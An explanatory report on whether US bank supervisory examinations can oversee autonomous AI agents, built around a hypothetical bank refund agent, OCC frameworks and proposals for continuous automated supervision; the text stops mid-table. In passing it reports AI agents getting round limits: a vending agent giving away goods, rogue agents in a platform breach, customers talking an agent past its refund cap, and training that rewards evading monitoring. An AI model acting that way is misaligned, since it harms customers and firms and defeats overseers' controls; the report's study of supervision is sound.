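# Can Supervisory Examinations Keep Up with Autonomous AI Agents?

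## What a supervisory examination is and what AI agents change

In most countries, public bodies called supervisors oversee banks, insurers and investment firms for as long as the firms stay in business. Supervisors do much of this work through examinations. Examiners ask a firm for documents, interview its staff, test samples of its work and write up findings, some of which the firm must address. This method developed around firms where people made the decisions or software applied fixed rules. Firms have begun to hand some of those decisions to AI agents, which choose their own steps and can take thousands a day.

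The United States is a convenient example because its bank supervisors publish their manuals. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and its examiners have a legal right of prompt access to any officer, employee or record of the bank. According to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*, a full examination mainly covers the competence of management, the quality of the bank's assets (mostly loans) and compliance with federal banking regulations. Every bank has a full examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and in good condition. "Small" meant less than $3 billion in assets until Congress raised the limit to $6 billion, which the supervisors adopted in September 2026 (OCC, *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks*, 2026). Supervisors continue to monitor small banks on the 18-month schedule remotely between examinations.

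A national bank with $8 billion in assets is too big for the 18-month cycle, so it has a full examination every year. It is also small enough that the OCC itself checks how it treats consumers. Above $10 billion, most of that work passes to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and both agencies then have an interest in how the bank handles the same customer's refund.

### How an examination runs

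The OCC's handbook for its examiners, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), sets out the order of work, which starts before anyone visits the bank. The examiner in charge reviews the OCC's existing plan for the bank and any patterns in customer complaints, then calls the bank's managers to ask what has changed in its operations, controls and personnel. A control is any rule, limit, check or approval meant to prevent or catch errors. This scoping produces a request letter to the bank and a memo that assigns each examiner an area. A new activity that the managers do not mention and no customer has complained about may get little attention that year.

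Suppose an examination covers the bank's refunds department. In the request letter, the examiners would probably ask for the department's written policies, complaint figures, reports from recent internal audits of the department and a list of the disputes it decided during the year. They hold an entrance meeting when they arrive and talk to managers and staff throughout the examination. The OCC wants them to discuss preliminary findings as they go, so that the bank can clear up misunderstandings and supply missing information.

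The next step is transaction testing. An examiner picks a selection of dispute files and checks whether the bank followed the rules in each one by answering the customer correctly and on time. The main purpose is to test the bank's controls. The OCC handbook calls for periodic testing "to validate key control functions and systems", even in low-risk areas. An examiner who finds three bad files out of forty wants to know which control failed. Finding the rest of the bad files is the bank's job, and the handbook explicitly tells examiners not to take it on except in unusual cases such as suspected fraud. If doubts about the bank's controls or audits persist, examiners can verify the records themselves. Asking the customers is rare, according to the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), and at midsize and large banks it needs a deputy comptroller's approval.

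How much to test is largely up to examiners, and their discretion has recently grown. Since January 2026, the OCC has dropped every examination requirement for banks with up to $30 billion in assets that came from its own policy rather than from statute or regulation. These included a rule that examiners test flood-insurance files at least once every three cycles. *Examinations* (2025) explains that examiners may now use more limited sampling and rely on the bank's own reports, provided they have first decided that those reports are reliable. So no OCC schedule determines whether or when an examiner pulls refund files at the $8 billion bank.

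At the end of the examination, the examiner in charge holds an exit meeting, where managers hear the conclusions and commit to corrections. The conclusions stay preliminary until the OCC sends the bank's board its written report and ratings from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

Short of a formal enforcement action, the weightiest finding is the "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written notice of a problem that the bank must correct. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, narrowed its use in a joint rule that took effect on 2 November 2026, as the law firm Orrick reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The text is in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). An examiner may now issue an MRA on either of two grounds:

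- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and the departure has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to cause the deposit insurance fund a material loss.
- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law or regulation.

Examiners can still raise a weakness that meets neither test as a "supervisory observation", which the bank does not have to act on. The OCC wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. In the refunds department, refusing refunds that the law requires is a violation and can support an MRA. But if staff keep poor records of why they refuse refunds, and nobody can yet point to a broken law or a serious loss, the examiner can probably make only an observation.

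Follow-up can take longer than the examination. The bank writes an action plan that addresses the root cause, sets deadlines and names the people responsible. Examiners first check the paperwork to see whether the bank did what it promised, then check separately whether the fix works and lasts.

The OCC assigns teams of examiners to work full time at the largest banks, and periodically rotates the examiner in charge to keep the role objective. These teams meet the legal requirement for a full examination by combining a year's smaller examinations, each covering a single product, function or risk, such as credit cards or internal audit. They also update their view of the bank's risks every quarter, generally within 55 days of the quarter's end. This is much closer to continuous oversight than an annual visit, but the examiners still read reports and test samples rather than watch transactions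 as they happen.

### Who checks first

The OCC has more than 2,500 examiners for the whole country, too few to re-check the industry's decisions. When supervision works, it is because the bank checks itself first. At large banks, the OCC (2025) expects a written framework that divides the job among three groups: the business units that take the risks, an independent risk management function, and internal audit. In the refunds department, a manager reviews the staff's decisions, risk or compliance staff outside the department test those decisions again, and auditors check whether the manager and the compliance staff are doing what they claim. A smaller bank may apply the same idea with only a handful of people.

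Examiners come last and assess the work of the bank's own controls and auditors. Under the OCC handbook for large banks, they grade both the internal controls and the audit programme as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak, and use the grades to decide how far to rely on them. They must review some of the internal auditors' working papers in every cycle, though the sample can be small. They usually review the external auditor's papers only if something looks wrong.

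So a few examiners can oversee a very large number of decisions, as long as someone inside the bank can tell good ones from bad ones. AI agents make that judgment harder.

### The refund agent

Now suppose the bank replaces most of the refunds department with an AI agent. A customer writes that she never made a $240 card payment. The agent looks up the payment, compares it with her history, asks her for a document if it needs one, accepts or rejects the claim, credits her account if it accepts, writes to her, and updates the record. Each step is an action, and no employee approves the actions individually. The agent takes 5,000 actions a day across all its customers.

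The software is an agent because the bank sets the goal and the software chooses how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study of four regulatory regimes, calls setting the goal "goal autonomy", which the human user keeps, and choosing the means "solution autonomy", which the user hands over. The study adds that an agent can use other software tools or other AI systems, and that it acts directly on the outside world, for instance by making payments. A conventional refund program also moves money without human approval, but a programmer has decided in advance what it will do in each case.

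*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents of this general kind as mainstream, widely used to produce software, run business activities and automate personal tasks. That description covers the whole economy, not banks specifically. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already treats AI agents as a practical issue for finance. Reed and colleagues quote its 2026 Mills Review on a "potential gap" between the outcomes of AI-mediated decisions and the regulator's ability to identify a responsible party. The refund agent is best read as a plausible example rather than a typical bank's current practice.

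### What changes for the examiner

Five thousand actions a day comes to about 1.8 million between annual examinations. Banks' payment systems have long handled more than that. Examiners cope with the volume because ordinary software treats the same input the same way every time, so an examiner who tests a rule once learns something about every case it covers.

That inference is much weaker for an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. The model found suitable products and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. A later version, with a better model and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system was then used at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over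 $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These were 2025 models running a toy business, so the results don't show how often current agents fail. They do show that good results with one group of users may not predict results with another group that asks for different things. This matters for a refund agent, whose customers have a reason to talk it into paying.

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone intending it. Reed and colleagues borrow the term "runtime behavioural drift" for an agent whose behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. Often the change is deliberate. The model provider, the company that built the underlying model, may release a new version between examinations, so that the agent an examiner tested in March is in an important sense a different one by September. A refunds department also changes through hiring and training, but rarely all at once.

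Speed matters because errors can accumulate before anyone looks. If only the examiner could notice, an agent that started misreading one type of dispute the week after the exit meeting could continue for most of a year. The bank's own staff should notice far sooner, but how much sooner depends on whether they check the agent's decisions nearly as fast as it makes them.

Reed and colleagues also point out that when a bank uses a supplier's model, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may not know those weaknesses. Commercial confidentiality can keep the developer from sharing what it knows, and some risks appear only when the parts are combined. The OCC has authority to examine work that outside companies do for banks, but it conducts those examinations on a cycle of 24, 36 or 48 months, with at least one interim review between them.

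One objection is that examiners have long managed with employees, who are also variable, hard to read and fast enough to do damage. Reed and colleagues answer that agents are less predictable than staff because they do not reason as people do. That seems a little beside the point, since examiners never needed to know how employees reasoned; they looked at whether the bank could catch employees' mistakes. A more important difference is that a flaw in the agent affects every case that triggers it, whereas a clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's files.

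### What "scale" could mean

Reed and colleagues conclude that retrospective oversight no longer manages risk effectively once regulated firms use autonomous AI. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing about the EU's AI Act rather than banking, likewise find that intermittent oversight leaves regulators without suitable tools to oversee agents or intervene. Both are legal analyses that reason from the assumptions behind existing rules, not from counts of what examiners caught or missed, so whether examinations can "scale" to agents in practice is still an open question. It is also several questions, because people who ask it may have different targets in mind.

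They may mean finding individual bad actions, such as the wrongly rejected $240 claim. They may mean finding a faulty system, such as an agent that regularly mishandles disputes from customers who write in Spanish. Or they may mean finding a badly managed firm, such as a bank that switched the agent on without testing it, or one where nobody reads the action log, the record of what the agent did and under whose authority. An examiner who reads 100 actions out of 1.8 million has practically no chance of finding one particular rejected claim, but might well notice the problem with Spanish-language disputes if it is common enough. The examiner may not need to read any actions to see that the bank's auditors have never looked at the agent.

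The OCC's examiners look mainly for badly managed firms, treat faulty systems as evidence of bad management, and leave individual errors to the bank. It is therefore a bit unfair to fault examinations for missing those errors. But this arrangement only works if the bank can find them, and proposals for what supervisors should do differ mostly in how much they rely on the bank to do so. One is that examiners should keep focusing on the bank's controls and require it to show that it tests, limits and monitors its agents. Another is that supervisors should do the monitoring themselves, more or less continuously, with automated tools that read firms' data as it comes in. A third is that the protection has to be built into the agents, as hard limits on what they can do and reliable records of what they did, before any of them handles a customer's account.

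## The case for examining a firm's controls

Supporters of this approach expect an examiner to check whether the bank knows what its agent is allowed to do, keeps it within those limits, monitors it and can stop it. They accept that no examiner will read 1.8 million agent actions a year, just as none ever read every card payment. Checking these controls is about as hard at 50,000 actions a day as at 5,000.

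Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. Harker concedes that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for banks' use of AI.

The argument works best for controls that sit outside the agent. Suppose the bank's payment system blocks any refund above $500 that comes from the agent. This limit is ordinary software, so a few tests of it give evidence about every refund the agent will attempt, however oddly the agent behaves. But a few tests can't establish whether the agent decides a $240 claim correctly, so the examiner has to judge whether the bank's own checks are good enough to establish that.

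There is some evidence that pressing firms to improve their controls helps. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, but banks were largely unaffected. The OCC (2024) gave part of the credit to its examiners, who had pushed banks for years to manage technology risks better. The OCC was judging its own work, though, and banks may have escaped for other reasons, such as which software they ran. An agent that wrongly rejects claims can also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because it can appear to be working normally.

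### What examiners already ask

Tolomia (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, writes in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that by early July 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in every routine bank examination. Examiners ask what technical limits a bank puts on its models, how staff review the output, and whether the bank can shut a system down in an emergency. They also ask who has the power to step in, what the backup plan is, and whether the AI tools use data without authorisation.

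Much of the questioning concerns suppliers. A bank has to explain whether its AI vendors and their subcontractors meet standards comparable to its own, and how it would stop relying on a vendor whose system an attacker had compromised. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were also asking whether banks use Chinese-developed models, whether they use agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

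Examiners have done all this without an AI rulebook, by extending the tools they already use for model risk, outside vendors and consumer protection, which supports Harker's case. But Tolomia describes the exercise as mainly fact-finding, and the agencies had not told banks to adopt any particular practice. A bank's statement that it has a kill switch tells the examiner very little until somebody tests it. The banks' answers will soon matter more, since JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned to deploy agents during 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

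### The OCC's framework

The fullest version of this approach is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that the agency issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC has called artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, since an executive order that autumn, and the term doesn't imply superhuman ability. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that the OCC considers the document the first of its kind. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

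Controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests that banks classify a use of AI by those consequences, how much human oversight it has, and "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much of the deciding and acting the bank has handed over). Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

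This is practical because an examiner who could not explain how a language model works can still ask what happens if it pays the wrong person. But it assumes that the bank can foresee the consequences from the permissions it grants, and that assumption is less safe for more capable systems. Anand and colleagues mention that rogue OpenAI agents were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A simple rules-based agent would not have reached that platform.

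The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The right-hand column below illustrates how the pillars could apply to the refund agent and doesn't come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might request about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | The document listing what the agent may and may not do; its access rights in the payment system |
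| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The bank's risk rating for the agent, with reasons |
| Control | Human oversight; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | Rules for when an employee must approve a refund; a list of the customer data the agent can open |
| Oversight | Human oversight; governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | The name of the accountable executive; error figures; the thresholds that trigger an alert |
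| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Results of the last shutdown test; the plan for handling claims without the agent |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Test results from before launch and after each model change; the vendor contract; auditors' working papers |

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not define a separate "risk appetite" (the amount of risk its board is willing to accept) for it. Examiners should match the depth of their work to the stakes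 of each use and, at a community bank, also to the bank's size and complexity.

### The refund agent under the framework

Suppose the $8 billion bank's examination falls in March 2027. Its policy document lets the agent refund up to $500 per claim and forbids it to close accounts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a bank may also record who can invoke an agent, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person should review its work or suspend it. The examiner compares the document with the agent's actual access rights. If the payment system would accept a $50,000 refund from the agent, the $500 limit is only an instruction, which the agent might misread or a customer might persuade it to ignore. The examiner can find this serious weakness without reviewing any claims.

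The bank has rated the agent "low risk" because most claims are small. An examiner following the framework would probably disagree, because the agent moves money and decides claims on its own, and some of its mistakes are harder to undo than others. Reversibility is one of the factors that Morrison Foerster lists. The bank can often reverse a refund it should not have paid, but a customer whose valid claim the agent rejected may give up.

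The examiner would next look at human oversight. The OCC distinguishes between an employee "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, and one "on the loop", who watches and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. At about six actions per claim, the agent's 5,000 daily actions amount to roughly 800 claims. If an employee took three minutes to approve each claim, the bank would need 40 hours of work a day, or five full-time people. It will probably require approval only for large or unusual claims and put someone on the loop for the rest. The examiner would then ask what that person sees and whether they have ever stopped the agent.

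An overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group of claims. Suppose the agent gets 2% of most claims wrong but 25% of those in Spanish, which make up 4% of the total. The overall error rate is then about 3%. If the bank's alert is set at 5%, it won't go off, and the monthly report will look fine. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. Here, examiners could ask the bank to split its error figures by language, which takes almost no effort.

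The examiner also asks when the bank last switched the agent off and what happened to the claims. The bank has replaced most of its refunds department, so it may no longer have enough people to handle 800 claims a day, and legal deadlines for answering customers still apply while the agent is off. A shutdown control is weak if the bank can't use it without missing those deadlines. Finally, the examiner asks for test results. The bank switched to a new version that the model provider released in June 2026, but nobody repeated the tests from before the launch.

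So the examiner might conclude that the bank can stop the agent but would struggle without it, that the $500 limit needs to move into the payment system, and that the bank does not know how well the agent decides claims. She would want the bank to retest the agent and check a sample of claims in each language, which would probably reveal the problem with Spanish-language claims.

The examiner in this story finds that the bank had no way to detect the faulty system, and she leaves the search for it to the bank. Supporters think examination should work this way. But she did not find the problem with the bank's controls until March. If the June update caused the fault, the fault had been present for nine months by then, and such delays are the main complaint of people who want continuous supervision.

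### State banking and insurance supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide with questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. According to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the guide is for examining both state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms. It covers generative AI, which federal guidance on model risk leaves out (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*). By mid-November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that states were making AI part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations for how firms document their use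 of it, manage the risks and protect consumers.

Insurance supervisors started earlier and have tried their method out. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance supervisors coordinate, drafted a set of questions called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. It has four parts, which Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists:

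- Exhibit A measures how much the insurer uses AI.
- Exhibit B covers governance, and comes as either a narrative or a checklist.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk systems.
- Exhibit D asks about the data behind the models.

The NAIC has since renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is a common way for states to gather evidence about how insurers use AI, not a certification, a rating or a new law. Insurers that used to say they govern AI responsibly may now have to provide evidence of how they do it.

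Twelve states have piloted the questions, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania. The NAIC had planned to start in January 2026, hoping to improve the tool and learn what further training regulators need. The NAIC (2026) was told at the end of August that the states had begun in March and met almost weekly. Some added the questions to examinations they had already scheduled, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change or add questions, which makes the results harder to compare. By late August the main product was a revised questionnaire, due for public comment in September, with adoption of a later version planned for the autumn meeting. The pilot is therefore better evidence of whether insurers can answer the questions than of whether the answers lead examiners to faulty systems.

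Exhibit C relies on the insurer's own judgment of which systems are high-risk, according to the NAIC, although a regulator may ask how the insurer reached that judgment. The NAIC's *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes a later revision that may have insurers answer Exhibit A using a threshold for "material" that they choose and disclose to the regulator. Relying on insurers' judgment keeps the workload down, but an insurer that misjudges a system may keep it out of the examiner's view. In the refund example, the examiner corrected the "low risk" rating only because the agent was already on her list.

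### Lighter treatment for low-risk uses

The same problem affects an argument from Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In a July 2026 speech, covered in *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026), she argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly, and described working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking. The case for lighter regulation is fairly strong, because a bank might have hundreds of AI tools that summarise meetings or search manuals, and an examiner who asks for test results on all of them will have less time for the one that moves money.

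Examining a firm's controls depends on the bank rating the risk of its tools correctly and rating them again when they change. Suppose a tool drafts replies to customers for staff to check, and the bank rates it low-risk. A year later, someone lets it send the routine replies itself. The model is the same, but customers now act on replies that no employee has checked. The OCC's framework covers this case because, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess a use whenever it changes materially. But someone at the bank has to recognise that letting the tool send replies was a material change.

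Bowman has not claimed that the existing tools are sufficient. In a May speech quoted by Tolomia, she said that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks for AI and that supervisors should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

### Guidance that leaves agents out

Critics of the controls approach can point out that the most relevant federal guidance does not apply to agents. That guidance covers model risk management, the long-standing discipline of how banks build, test and monitor the statistical models behind decisions such as lending. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 version. The new text appears in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, and as the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".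 The agencies also state that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not complying with the guidance.

The guidance would be a poor fit for the refund agent for other reasons too. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and this bank has $8 billion. Their definition of a "model" also leaves out rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That would exclude many simple rule-based agents, including some of the kind the OCC uses as its example of a risky agent.

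In September, Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The November framework partly addresses this complaint. In it, the OCC notes that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. Morrison Foerster adds that some of the April principles may still be instructive for agents, with testing adapted to how fast a system changes and how much it depends on outside suppliers. But the framework is for examiners and does not set out what banks must do. The agencies also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

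Supporters reply, first, that banks pay attention to guidance even when it isn't binding. Schroeder notes that they typically comply closely with documents like the November framework. A sensible compliance officer will read the list of what examiners may ask about and prepare answers.

The other reply is that guidance was never the legal basis for criticising a bank. Under an OCC regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile, examiners may not issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) because a bank failed to follow guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of good practice. Their criticisms should address specific practices that could threaten the bank's soundness, harm consumers or lead to violations of law. On this view the April statement changed little, because an examiner who found the $50,000 hole in the refund agent's limits could criticise it without mentioning guidance.

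This reply is good, but it works only if the examiner can still act on a specific practice that could cause harm but has not yet done so.

### What an examiner can do about a weak control

Under the November 2026 rule, if a weak control has not led to a violation of law and does not threaten material financial harm, examiners can make only a supervisory observation, which the bank may ignore.

Whether an examiner can argue that the bank should expect material harm depends on the type of weakness. If the refund agent can send $50,000 refunds, a determined group of fraudsters might steal a large sum in a night, and the examiner could plausibly make that argument. It is harder to make for the untested model update. At 800 claims a day averaging $240, the agent handles about $70 million of claims a year. If it wrongly paid 2% of that, the bank would lose about $1.4 million, while a bank of this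 size might earn $80 million. Wrongly rejecting claims would save the bank money, at least until customers sued. So the examiner can only make an observation unless she can show that particular rejections broke the law, and for that she needs the test results that the bank did not produce.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC as Comptroller of the Currency, intends much of this. In the OCC (2026) announcement of the final rule, he called it critical that examiners and banks prioritise "material financial risks and substantive violations of law". When the agencies proposed the rule, they said that, in their judgment and experience, supervisory resources are best focused on practices likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances, in a passage quoted by the Financial Services Forum's *Comment Letter on OCC Heightened Standards Proposal* (2026). Each finding takes up the time of examiners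 and bank staff, so a bank with forty open findings about paperwork may give less attention to a problem that could make it fail.

The OCC would go further. Under a rule it proposed in August, it would divide violations of law into "substantive" and "technical" ones and handle those that are not substantive outside the MRA process, so that it can concentrate on the violations that most affect a bank or its customers. Whether late or badly explained refund decisions would count as substantive may depend on how many customers they affected, which an examiner who reads forty files cannot easily know.

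In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap the policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported the senator's warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. The warning was about cyber risk more than refunds, but the difficulty is the same. Examining controls is valuable because an examiner can spot a weakness before it does damage. A rule that gives little weight to a weakness until the damage is likely and financially large removes part of that value.

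Supporters can answer that the new test covers harm the examiner could reasonably expect, as well as harm that has already happened. The OCC has also said that it may escalate to enforcement against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank. And a bank's managers may fix a weakness just because an examiner pointed it out. Many probably will when the fix is cheap, such as splitting error figures by language. It is much harder to ask a bank to rehire part of the refunds department, so that the agent can be switched off, in a letter that the bank may ignore.

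### Rewarding paperwork

Another complaint is that examining controls rewards banks for having documents. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a framework of 230 control objectives, developed with more than 100 financial institutions. Many of the objectives call for evidence meant to withstand audit and supervisory review. A bank could collect plenty of this evidence without knowing whether its AI agent decides claims correctly, although the law firm says the framework is "not another governance checklist".

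American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April guidance and suggests some better questions. A bank with excellent policies could still lack a good answer to any of them. Can the bank produce an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and employees' personal accounts? Does anyone read the logs of what staff type into those tools in context, or does the bank only search them for keywords? Who is accountable if an agent's decisions fall more heavily on one group of customers?

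Gould makes a similar complaint about supervision, that examiners have paid too much attention to policies and documentation. The OCC's remedy is to give process findings less weight, but to answer the critic's questions, examiners would have to look harder at process to see whether it works in practice.

The best argument for reading the bank's documents is that an examiner needs them to find where its practice differs from what it says. The $500 limit in the policy was useful because she could check it against the payment system. The bank's claim that it can shut the agent down is useful if she asks to watch someone do it on a test account, and then asks who will handle the next day's 800 claims. These checks are quick however many actions the agent takes. The OCC lets each examiner decide whether to make them or rely on the bank's own reports.

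## The case for continuous, automated supervision

Suppose the June update did cause the refund agent's problem with Spanish-language claims. The agent handles about 32 of those claims a day and gets a quarter of them wrong, so by the time the examiner arrives in March, it has made roughly 2,200 wrong decisions. If somebody had noticed within a week, it would have made about 56.

To shorten such delays, supporters of continuous supervision want AI systems to read most of the data from firms' agents as it arrives and people to investigate whatever those systems flag.

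Annual examinations are also poorly suited to how fast the technology changes. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the FCA's board, Mills (2026) counted more than 20 frontier (most advanced) models released between late 2025 and July 2026. Some newer models keep learning after a firm deploys them, which Mills notes makes them harder to test and audit. Agents can also work alone for longer. Mills cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which measures software tasks by how long they take a person. The length of task that models can complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

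### From three assumptions to real-time oversight

Reed and colleagues give the most detailed argument that retrospective supervision fails for agents. They say supervisors assume that a firm can predict the risks of its work, put controls in place, and explain what went wrong if a control fails. It makes little sense to blame a bank for a risk it could not have known about or prevented. Reed and colleagues argue that agents weaken all three assumptions.

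An agent chooses its own route to a goal, so the bank can't list in advance everything it might do. But Reed and colleagues accept that firms may still foresee general categories of risk, and for many purposes that is enough. For example, the bank needs to expect that someone will try to talk the agent into a bad refund, but it doesn't need to predict the exact conversation.

Control is harder because staff cannot correct decisions they never see. Reed and colleagues add that training may reward an agent for getting around the monitoring and limits that keep it from its goal. But they conclude that firms must restrict agents by technical means rather than rely on reviewing their decisions. A bank that does this regains a good deal of control over what the agent can do, but not over whether it decides claims well.

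The argument about explanation is stronger. A language model asked why it rejected a claim will give a plausible reason, which may not be the real one. Supervisors need the real reason to judge whether the bank's proposed fix will work. The bank can still investigate by giving the agent the same claim in English and in Spanish and comparing the decisions. But this takes time and requires the model version that made the original decision, which the provider may have withdrawn.

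Reed and colleagues then describe how these problems affect a firm's own governance. Poor foresight undermines the risk assessment and the safeguards that depend on it, and poor explanations make failures harder to spot and correct. As a result, the firm may follow every procedure and still not control the agent.

### Whether one breach predicts the next

Supervisors look for patterns in failures so that they can tell firms what to guard against. Reed and colleagues' most important claim for examinations is that an agent's decisions vary so much that one breach offers little insight into whether the same agent, or a similar one, will act that way again. If they are right, an examiner who finds three bad refunds in forty files would learn almost nothing beyond those three errors.

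Reed and colleagues cite no evidence for this assertion, and it is probably wrong as a general statement. What an examiner can learn from a breach depends on its cause. Suppose she finds a wrongly rejected claim and has the bank run it through the agent another 20 times on a test account. If the agent rejects it 19 times, the fault is stable, and similar claims are probably going wrong too. If the agent rejects it only once, the error is rarer and she can't predict which claim it will affect next, but she can run more claims to estimate how often it happens.

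The paper's example of the Dutch tax authority supports the same point. The authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. Although the system wasn't an agent that chose its own steps, an examiner who understood one of those decisions would have learned a lot about the others.

The claim is more convincing when the model or the agent's behaviour has changed since the breach. This weaker claim, that findings about agents go out of date quickly, is still an argument against annual examinations.

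The stronger claim would also undermine the case for continuous monitoring. An automated monitor flags an action because it resembles a known problem or departs from the usual pattern. If breaches had nothing in common, the monitor would have much less to look for, and catching one would not help anyone prevent the next. Mills, by contrast, expects AI-enabled supervision to be useful because it can find patterns across firms. Delay and findings that go out of date are therefore better arguments for continuous supervision than the idea that every breach is a one-off.

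### Why the supervisor should watch

Delay is a reason to monitor the agent, but the bank could do the monitoring itself. It could compare its agent's decisions every day, and the OCC already expects banks to find their own errors. Reed and colleagues mention both monitoring by the firm and direct monitoring by the regulator.

Their best reason for doubting the firm is its incentives. A bank that monitors its agent closely creates evidence that it knew about a problem and then has to act, while one that monitors very little can plausibly say it didn't know. The evidence can also expose a firm under several laws at once. In the paper's example, monitoring required by the FCA reveals bias, and the same finding puts the firm in breach of data protection law and the EU's AI Act. The refund bank has another reason not to look, because wrongly rejected claims save it money.

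Supervisors could improve these incentives without doing the monitoring themselves, by requiring banks to monitor, penalising those that don't and being more lenient with banks that report their own problems. According to Reed and colleagues, the UK's data protection regulator already takes self-reporting into account when responding to a breach. But someone still has to check that the bank's monitoring is real, and if an examiner does this once a year, much of the delay returns. A supervisor that receives the data can see the results for itself. It can also compare one bank with another, which the banks can't do.

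Reed and colleagues conclude that human reviewers will need real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation, clear routes for escalating problems, and possibly the power to suspend an agent. They think this oversight is feasible only through automation, almost certainly by supervisory AI systems. Microsoft funded the research, but the conclusions do not obviously favour AI suppliers, since they include bringing those suppliers within financial regulation too.

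### The Mills Review's plan

The Mills Review has a more detailed plan, the Agentic Supervisory Model. It explains this with an "autonomy spectrum" of five levels, each named after the role left for the human. The refunds column in the table is an illustration, and the last column gives Mills's examples of what AI could do for the FCA.

| Human's role | What the AI does | In a refunds department | At the FCA |
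|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task on request | Summarises a dispute | Searches, summarises, drafts and checks information |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with a person | Works through the evidence with an employee | Gives the same kinds of help |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Suggests accepting or rejecting a claim | Monitors risk indicators, links evidence across firms, proposes further enquiries |
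| Approver | Prepares actions for a person to authorise | Prepares a refund for sign-off | Prepares information requests and findings, escalates outliers |
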